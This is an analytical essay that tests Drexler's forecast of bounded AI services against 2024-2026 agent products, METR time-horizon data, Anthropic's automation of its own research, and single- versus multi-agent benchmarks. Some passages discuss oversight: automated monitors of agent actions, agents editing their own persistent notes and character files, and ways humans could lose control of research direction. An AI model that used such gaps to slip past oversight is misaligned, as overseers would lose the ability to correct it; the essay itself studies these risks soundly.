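The breadth of ChatGPT agent is open to argument. OpenAI wrote that the new abilities came together "within one model", and the *ChatGPT agent system card* presents a new model in the same family as OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with a browser, a terminal and links to outside accounts as tools. Somebody could test the tools on their own, but not the planning and the reading. One could still see the product as Drexler's coordinating service, with browsing and research as the services behind one window. Deep research also remained available as a specialist service, which users could select from a menu when they wanted a slower and more detailed report.

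Claude Code is hard to classify because it is labelled a coding tool but is also used for other work. Anthropic built it for programmers, and programming is still the main reason people buy it. But nothing in its design confines it to code, so its job stays narrow only as long as its user keeps asking for the same kind of task.

A scheduled task, such as a report that runs every Monday, is not self-starting, because the user chose both the task and the time. With OpenClaw's heartbeat, the user chooses the time and the checklist, and the model works out whether anything needs doing and what. That is a step toward a self-starting agent, though a small one while the checklist is short and the user wrote it.

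Running without an end is OpenClaw's weakest breach of Drexler's model, though it looks like the clearest. Google's translation service also runs day and night, in episodes of one sentence each. OpenClaw's episodes are short too, but in each one the model reads what it wrote in earlier ones. If it is trying to get a refund from an airline that does not answer, it writes a line in its diary and the episode ends. The next day the heartbeat starts a new episode, and the model tries again. The goal persists across episodes, even though each episode is bounded and the weights never change.

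This takes both memory and a timer. Without the timer, the model wouldn't act on the diary entry until the user next asked for something, and if there were no diary, it would have no record of the refund when the timer started it. A user could use the same arrangement for a goal with no natural end, such as increasing a bank balance, which is the case that worried Drexler in section 14.8. So whether OpenClaw is a service depends on the instruction its owner types, not on the program's form.

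### How long a job can one system finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and times them. It then runs agents six times on each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

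For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. If h were 2 hours and b were 1 (invented values), the agent would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

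METR warns that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at a given length is an average, and an agent's chance varies from task to task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The people in the comparison have little background on each task, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff.

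| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January re-estimate on a larger set of tasks. They are less exact than they look. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set, so changing the tasks alone lengthened it by more than half. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

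When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To locate h, METR needs tasks shorter than h, which the agent usually completes, and tasks longer than h, which it usually fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks available, almost any large h fits the results.

METR responded with longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits The Information, a technology news site, with the main result, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete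 Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had given a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration after 2024. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the one-hour figure METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This growth has two opposite implications for the products forecast. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, well specified and checkable by a computer, so they look very much like bounded tasks in Drexler's sense. A horizon that grows from minutes to a week therefore shows that one system can finish much larger bounded jobs, but it is not evidence that the system has an open-ended goal, or that anybody wants it to have one.

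But METR also leaves out jobs that divide easily. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Drexler argued in section 19.6 that managing services (choosing systems, supplying them and checking their quality, among other things) consists of bounded tasks that different systems could do. In a week-long debugging job, one agent does nearly all of this in a single run. Some products, including Claude Code, can give parts of a job to helpers, but the helpers are usually more copies of a general model.

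Agents also look more capable when their tasks are easy to check. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents, where the length of task that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR had itself already found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In its November update, models were weaker on judgement-heavy tasks than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. If that gap lasts, customers have a practical reason to keep giving agents jobs with a definite end, even if the agents' design allows open-ended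 work.

### Fixed weights and changing notes

All four products have the same entry for weights because the companies train a model centrally, release it, and replace it some months later. Drexler predicted this in section 16, using the example of self-driving cars, and two of his other points there also fit the agent products well. First, an agent may need human advice when it meets a common situation for the first time. Supplying that advice would be an intolerable burden for a single agent, but a small one for each of many agents that share what they learn. Second, if developers promptly correct each new kind of error, any one of N agents has at most a 1 in N chance of being the one that encounters it.

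With 10,000 agents, that chance is 0.01 per cent. An agent that learned alone would have to make every mistake itself. Nobody sells a popular agent whose weights change with each customer's use, probably in good part because of these economics.

His argument requires that the agents "share similar tasks" (16.7). Drexler's cars mostly met this condition, since roads are much the same for every car. But many of the things an office assistant has to learn are true of only one office. A firm may send its invoices on Thursdays, or have a customer who dislikes the telephone. Knowing such things is most of what makes an assistant more useful than a new hire. Pooling experience from 10,000 firms doesn't help an assistant learn them, because only one firm's experience is relevant, so N is 1. The firm may not want its habits pooled anyway.

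The companies and Steinberger solved it with text files. A language model's behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its weights, so an agent that reads its own notes at the start of a job behaves differently from one without them. In 37.6.7, Drexler describes ways of giving a network an external memory to handle long inputs and large bodies of information, but he does not discuss what would follow if the memory outlasted the task.

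A company tests a release before its customers have used it. Six months later, a customer may be running the same weights with several hundred notes that the agent wrote, a combination the company never tested. When the company replaces the weights, the notes stay, so the new model receives instructions that the old one wrote. An OpenClaw user can also switch from one company's model to another's and keep the agent's diary and self-description.

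The notes can also hold small programs or sets of instructions. Both Claude Code and OpenClaw can write these and reuse them in later jobs, so their abilities grow a little in use. In section 3.5, Drexler says that a system can build a new capability without modifying itself, and on that account the agent has only made a tool. But he allows that "self modification" is a natural name when the new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. An agent that edits the file describing its own character comes uncomfortably close to that.

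An always-running assistant that keeps notes is still a long way from an AGI agent. Notes can't make a model better at mathematics the way further training could. Users can also read the notes, so they can correct a line or delete the whole file, which returns the agent to the tested version. This is one of the controls Drexler lists in section 12.7, where a developer restarts a system from a saved state to limit what it retains. Learning inside the weights would offer no control this simple. However, the control works only for users who open the files, and an always-running assistant is attractive because they don't have to.

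### The score against each kind of agent

Drexler's forecast about products was right if the alternative is AGI agents in his sense. No widely used product from 2024 to 2026 rewrote its own weights or built its own successor, and users set the goals. OpenClaw has the most features of a unified agent, but even there somebody else develops the model.

The absence of AGI agents on sale by 2026 is only weak evidence for Drexler's forecast, because few of his critics expected any by then. To use invented figures, if the chance of seeing none was 0.95 under his forecast and 0.9 under the rival view, someone who first thought the two equally likely would now give the forecast a probability of only about 51 per cent.

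Unified agents are a harder test of the forecast, because general models that would take any job were a real possibility and Drexler had expected systems built for particular jobs. He was wrong about how wide a range of tasks each product would handle. Devin fits his forecast, but ChatGPT agent was designed to be general, OpenClaw was general from the start, and Claude Code became general because its users found that it could be. The merger of Operator into ChatGPT agent is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI tried selling task-focused agents side by side and gave up in under six months. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting how much oversight the agent requires from users to make it more useful, so it evidently wants to take up less of their attention, as the buyer in the earlier example did.

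The forecast did better on boundedness. Most jobs people gave these agents had an end, and the user decided when the next one began. The exception is the always-running agent with a diary and a timer, which hardly existed in 2025, when Drexler's other expectations were failing. The remaining part of the forecast was that products would stay fixed between tested releases. The weights did, but the agents' notes changed.

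Four well-known products are a poor sample of a market. Companies also run thousands of narrow agents that answer customers or check invoices and don't get launch announcements. OpenAI first limited ChatGPT agent to 40 messages a month on its cheaper paid plans, hardly enough for most subscribers to hand it their work. The test for this forecast was what most customers do, so Drexler's score on width could still improve if single-purpose products turned out to handle a large enough share of agent work to outweigh the direction in which the best-known products moved.

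## Is AI research being automated piece by piece, and who sets its direction?

Anthropic sells its Claude models to programmers and also uses them to write the software that trains the next Claude. Drexler's report separates those two roles (I.6). He expected a varied collection of tools to take over the tasks of AI research one at a time. He thought it unlikely that a world-class research process would sit inside one general system (33.3). In section 27, he forecasts that people will keep authority over strategic decisions, which in an AI laboratory include the choice of what to research.

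Drexler's forecast doesn't imply slow progress. He called research automation "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion" in the title of his first section. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore can't distinguish his forecast from its rivals. It matters more which systems do the work and who sets their goals.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. This share includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given figures of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates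 the gain in productivity.

The share of code written by AI is weak evidence about either forecast. Drexler expected machines to take over implementation while people described the tasks and judged the results, but a unified agent on its way to running the whole laboratory would also write the code.

Anthropic's account of how responsibility grows with seniority is more useful. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method. Senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that in engineering, people still give Claude a goal but no longer need to specify the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still far behind them at choosing goals.

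Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code produce the same results faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure. Anthropic fixes the goal and the scoring method in advance, which makes this a bounded task in Drexler's sense.

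In another experiment, which left more to the agents, Anthropic asked them whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric before the agents began, which is a good part of setting a research direction.

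### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale of automation levels from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the results for August.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
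|---|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Less than large parts of a task | Most of the work | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | about two-thirds, by subtraction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task | Write a high-level prompt and supervise | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | none |

The share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent in February. On this scale, "leads" describes who does the labour, not who sets the direction. The Los Angeles Times headline *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) is fair only as a description of the labour, since a person still decides what to ask for.

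The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

So Claude graded itself, on a list of tasks that Anthropic had drawn up. The steps in the scale may also exaggerate the speed of the change. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 once Claude can work from a general instruction without close direction. If many tasks were just short of that point in February, a modest improvement would have moved many of them to AL4 at once. Anthropic has asked other laboratories to publish the same measures with a public method, and until they do, nobody can compare its 26 per cent with their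 figures.

The tree looks much like Drexler's picture of research and development. It has hundreds of distinct tasks, and some are more automated than others, which is what he meant by "step by step."

### Checks from outside

Nearly all public evidence on the automation of AI research depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The main exception so far is an investigation by METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic let METR see data on its training methods, its computing use and the performance of its unreleased models, and METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees.

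METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much less confidence.

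Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster.

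Anthropic's self-assessment had already caused one disagreement. The company has set an early-warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

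Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for the speedup in labour. By October, estimates in informal Slack polls had reached about 12 times, and METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

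A twelvefold gain for individuals could still fit a twofold gain for the company. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. If the staff were right about a twelvefold gain on the tasks they had in mind, Amdahl's law implies that those tasks would take up a little under half of the time that progress needs without AI. The rest would be work that AI hardly speeds up, such as waiting for training runs or deciding what to try. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that AI has entered some parts of the research process and not others.

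METR's interviews are consistent with this. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". McCandlish summarizes METR's view as being that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

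It is harder to say whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets a laboratory do research 25 per cent faster. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the wait for the next model falls from 12 months to 9.6 and then to 7.7. If each improvement needs 25 per cent more research than the last, the wait stays at 12 months. One doubling of the pace isn't enough to distinguish these cases. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next year, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it had no confidence in the conclusion. Drexler's forecast doesn't depend on the answer, since a pool of tools and a single agent could both be part of such a loop or run out of easy gains.

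### One model in many jobs

In one respect that Drexler thought important, Anthropic's development process still fits his picture of stable systems that build stable systems. The models METR examined included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Like the agents on sale, each keeps its weights fixed while it works. Improvement happens when people train a new model, test it and decide what to do with it.

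The tools are much less varied than Drexler expected. Section 10.2 describes automation by diverse, specialised tools. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, which resembles his community of services, but the work in its index is done by versions of one general model that differ mainly in their prompts, tools and permissions.

This partly breaks the separation in I.6. A customer who asks Claude to translate a letter now uses a model that can also shorten a training run. Nobody added that skill for translation, and removing it would take extra work. Access is still separate, because the customer's copy isn't connected to Anthropic's training code or computers.

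The shared model also weakens the checks. Drexler's scheme relies on systems that criticise one another, and at Anthropic one Claude reviews code written by another. Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, but the company presents those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result doesn't show how well Claude catches the kinds of mistakes Claude makes.

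OpenAI's stated aim goes further. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, due by March 2028, that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Anthropic too as one of several companies focusing on AI that improves itself with little or no human help. If these companies succeed, a large part of a world-class research process could run inside one general system, which Drexler thought unlikely. But a target is only evidence of what a company intends. An automated researcher that took its questions from people and stopped when it had answered them would also still be a service, though a very broad one.

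The research forecast was therefore right about the process and mostly wrong about the tools. AI took over the tasks in stages, people still describe many of those tasks, and no measured part of Anthropic's work runs from problem to deployment without a person. The lack of variety among the tools is largely a result of their not being specialised, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second, independent failure of the forecast.

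### Who picks the problems

Section 24 of Drexler's report distinguishes three roles for people in AI research: participation, guidance and monitoring. He argued that people can guide and monitor research from outside its central loop, so they need not slow it down. Participation is the role that has shrunk at Anthropic, where one employee said in May that they had not written any code for about five months.

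Machines also do most of the monitoring. An automated monitor checks the agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This is consistent with Drexler's forecast, because he expected people to give up fast, tactical decisions.

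Section 27 concerns the role of guiding research, and a test of judgement by Anthropic gives some idea of how secure that role is for people. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favoured Claude Opus 4.5 in 51 per cent of comparisons and Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

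Those moments were chosen in a way that favours the machine. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent is also right for Mythos Preview, its advice would beat the researcher's more than half the time only if over two-thirds of real decisions were ones where people go astray. Anthropic doesn't report that proportion.

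Anthropic suggests in its essay that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and needs few rare insights. Of the futures it describes, it thinks the evidence points to one in which AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results. It considers AI systems that build their own successors a plausible later step.

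The volume of work is putting pressure on people's role. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code, and that staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A leader may lose little by choosing among excellent options, as Drexler argues, but someone has to draw up those options. Suppose agents propose 400 projects a month, Claude picks the best ten, and the head of research funds three. Her choice among the ten is real, but Claude has rejected the other 390, and she may never know what they were.

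People visibly kept the power to decide at the top of companies and governments in 2026. OpenAI's managers paused training after incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace, and President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed him. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points to an awkward contrast between Amodei's appeal and his own company's doubled pace. The contrast is evidence of competition among companies, not of a transfer of authority to AI. Drexler forecast that competition would give leaders little reason to hand strategy to machines, but he did not claim that they would like competing.

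Drexler's forecast that leaders will keep authority over strategic decisions has held so far, but it hasn't faced a hard test, which would come when AI systems make those decisions excellently. Anthropic says they are still much worse than people at choosing goals, so leaders have little temptation yet to hand the decisions over.

### Signs that the choice had passed

Anthropic's index would miss some ways people could lose control of the direction of AI research. AL5 requires an AI system to find the problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no human involvement. If a laboratory let Claude choose every research question but kept one person to approve each release, its share at AL5 would stay at zero.

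Figures on how projects are chosen would be more telling. A laboratory could record who first proposed each project, how often senior staff rejected or rewrote a model's suggested agenda, and what they did with proposals the model had ranked low. Anthropic already reports how it divides computing power. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the amount used for AI research went to safety work. It could as easily report how much went to projects that Claude had proposed. If that share approached 100 per cent and rejections approached zero, the authority forecast would be failing in substance, even if a person still signed off on every project.

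If a later model won most of the comparisons on the test of research judgement in which the researcher had chosen well, that would show only that a laboratory could gain by letting the model choose. The proper test of Drexler's forecast would then be how often the people in charge still overruled the model.

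## Could bounded services have done the same work as well as agents?

Drexler claims in sections 4.5 and 13.5 of his report that the services design gives up no efficiency or generality. Nobody seems to have set out to test this. But since 2024, researchers and companies have often compared systems that divide a job among several parts with systems that give the whole job to one agent, and their results are relevant to his claim.

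### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Developers mostly build on a language model in one of three ways. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the steps and calls the model at each one. In an orchestrated team, one copy of a model splits up the job, hands the pieces to other copies, called subagents, and combines their results. A single agent works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until it finishes. Its whole history stays in its context, the text that a model can read at one time.

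The workflow, the team and the single agent are all services by Drexler's definition if the job has an end. The workflow and the team are closer to the structure he recommends in section 12.7, where developers can test each part and control what information reaches it. The single agent represents the unified agent, so comparing it with the other two tests whether keeping the parts separate has any disadvantage.

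To isolate the effect of structure, an experimenter has to use the same model, tasks, tools and budget for every design. The budget is the easiest to get wrong. Companies charge for models by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, and a model that writes more tokens of reasoning usually answers better. If a team of agents uses four times as many tokens as a single agent and does better, the extra tokens may explain the whole difference.

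Even a fair comparison only partly tests Drexler's claim, because the team members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, while his components are distinct systems, such as one for vision and another for planning movement. The experiments therefore measure what is lost by dividing the work, but not most of what Drexler expected developers to gain from distinct components, including the independent checks he describes in 12.8.

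### A fixed recipe for repairing software

The best early result for bounded services came from software repair. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers needed autonomous agents for this work, and built a system in which the model never chooses the next step. The system's code gives the model a bug report and a list of the project's files, and prompts it to pick out the suspicious ones. The code then shows it outlines of those files, followed by the relevant passages, until the model has identified the lines to change. The model writes 40 candidate repairs. The code tests them and submits the most common version among those that did best.

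With GPT-4o, this workflow repaired 96 of the 300 real bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, or 32 per cent, at an average cost of 70 cents per bug. That was the best score of any open-source system. SWE-agent, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repaired 23 per cent at $1.62 per bug. Moatless, an agent that used GPT-4o like the workflow, repaired 24.7 per cent but was cheaper, at 14 cents per bug, or about 57 cents per successful repair against the workflow's $2.19. The best commercial system, which was closed-source, repaired 43 per cent. Xia and colleagues took their rivals' scores from a public leaderboard or the rivals' own papers, and many of the rivals used other models, so this was not a controlled test.

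Their results are better evidence for the advantages Drexler claimed for separate parts. Because the steps were fixed, Xia and colleagues could measure each one alone, which shows where the system could be improved. When the model chose files from the list, it included the right ones 79 per cent of the time, for 2 cents. It was much worse at writing tests. It produced 213 that seemed to reproduce a bug, but only 94 of them showed the bug as fixed when run on the developers' actual repair.

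The comparison between the workflow and agents is now out of date. Xia and colleagues thought agents did badly because they misused their tools, wandered through 30 or 40 turns and could not notice their own mistakes. Those were weaknesses of 2024 models, and METR's estimates of models' time horizons have since risen from minutes to many hours. As models get better at making decisions, taking those decisions away from them helps less.

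A workflow also covers only the jobs its designers planned for. This one would not help someone move a project to a new database. Drexler would answer that the pool of services can build another workflow for that. This is reasonable if enough people want the same thing done, but less so for a job that comes up once.

### Paying for more tokens

Anthropic's research product uses an orchestrated team of agents. A lead agent plans the search, sends subagents to research different parts of the question in parallel, and writes the answer from their reports. Anthropic found in 2025 that, on an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the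 single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

This result is weaker support for dividing the work than it looks, because the budgets were very different. Anthropic estimated that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the extra tokens. Epoch AI makes the same point about several products that run copies of a model in parallel.

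In practice, though, a buyer can't always get the same gain by letting a single agent spend more, because that agent's context eventually fills up, while each subagent has its own. Willison quotes Anthropic's description of search as compression, in which subagents read a lot and pass only the important parts to the lead agent.

The extra tokens may also be cheap compared with people's time. Suppose, with an invented price, that the single agent costs $1 per question and the team $3.75. If an employee's time costs $100 an hour, as in the earlier example of the buyer, the team pays for itself once it saves the employee about 100 seconds on each question. But for a company that answers a million routine questions a day, the extra $2.75 per question would add up to a ruinous $2.75 million a day.

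Dividing the system into separate parts did not make it easy to maintain either. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, uses Anthropic's product as a case study. When answers were poor, the developers needed records of each run to work out which part to change. Because the agents ran for a long time, a software update could also reach them halfway through a job.

### The same budget with different structures

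Kim, Gu and colleagues, mostly at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to a fair test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every structure the same instructions, tools and reasoning budget, which was about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

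They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to an orchestrator, debated among themselves, or did both. The table gives average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
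| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, but teams did much better at financial analysis and much worse at planning. The small differences in the middle rows are best treated as ties, especially for software repair and command-line jobs, where Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per combination and each score could be off by about 20 percentage points.

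Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds, teams lose their advantage on any given kind of work as models improve. The threshold is only a rough guide, though. The study had just six benchmarks, so Kim and colleagues treat the statistical relation behind the threshold as directional evidence rather than a confirmed effect. On the command-line jobs, a single agent scored below the threshold, but using a team still didn't help much.

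Teams were clearly less efficient. Overall, the single agent succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and the teams with an orchestrator 46.3 per cent, but the single agent got about three times as many successes per token. If the budgets were equal, this is presumably because messages between agents counted towards the tokens per success but not towards the matched budget. The number of turns also grew quickly with team size, from about 7 for one agent to 28 for a team with an orchestrator and 44 for a team whose members also wrote to each other. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. A pool of thousands of services could not work this way, though Drexler never suggested that every service should consult all the others.

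Two side experiments by Kim and colleagues, both on web research, bear on the argument between Drexler and Ngo over the service that coordinates the others. In one, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one for all three companies' models, so the coordinator may not need to be the most capable part. The other mixed different models within a team, which might have helped if variety were valuable in itself. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points above them. These were all general models, so the results don't show how a team of purpose-built specialists would do.

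### What a handoff loses

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why the results differed so much. In one planning task, an agent had to make a wall out of stone blocks. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and make the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to build the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

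For a financial question about a merger, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions, another the company's filings, and a third assess the effect on operations. Each could work without the others' findings until the orchestrator combined them. The single agent searched one thing after another and did not search widely enough.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain mathematically why a handoff can lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the message that one member of a team writes from C for the next member. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C gives about Y, then

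I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

because M contains nothing about Y that was not already in C. The lowest possible error rate for somebody who sees only M is therefore at least as high as for somebody who sees C. The proof is simple. An agent with C could always write M itself, ignore the rest and answer as the recipient would have done, so having C can't be a disadvantage.

They tested this on questions that need several facts in sequence, giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent correctly on average across four models and two sets of questions. Agents that debated got 38.0 per cent, and a pipeline of planner, workers and editor, the closest of the five to a fixed workflow, got 37.6 per cent. These gaps are small, and Tran and Kiela claim only that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the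 best, except with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They also found it hard to make budgets equal. Google's Gemini models wrote less visible reasoning than their budget allowed when called once, and more when a team called them several times, which biased the comparison in the teams' favour.

The proof assumes that a model uses everything in its context perfectly. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela point out that a short, well-chosen message can then be more useful than the full record. The inequality also applies only when the message comes entirely from the single agent's context. It does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the subagents each read web pages that the single agent never reached, so their reports contained new information.

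Losing information in handoffs matters more when each step depends on the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each handoff has a 5 per cent chance of dropping a detail needed later. A chain of ten handoffs then has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of losing nothing, and a detail lost early can spoil everything after it. If ten subagents search separate sources and report once each, the chance that all ten reports are intact is also about 60 per cent. But on average 9.5 of the reports are intact, and a faulty one doesn't damage the others.

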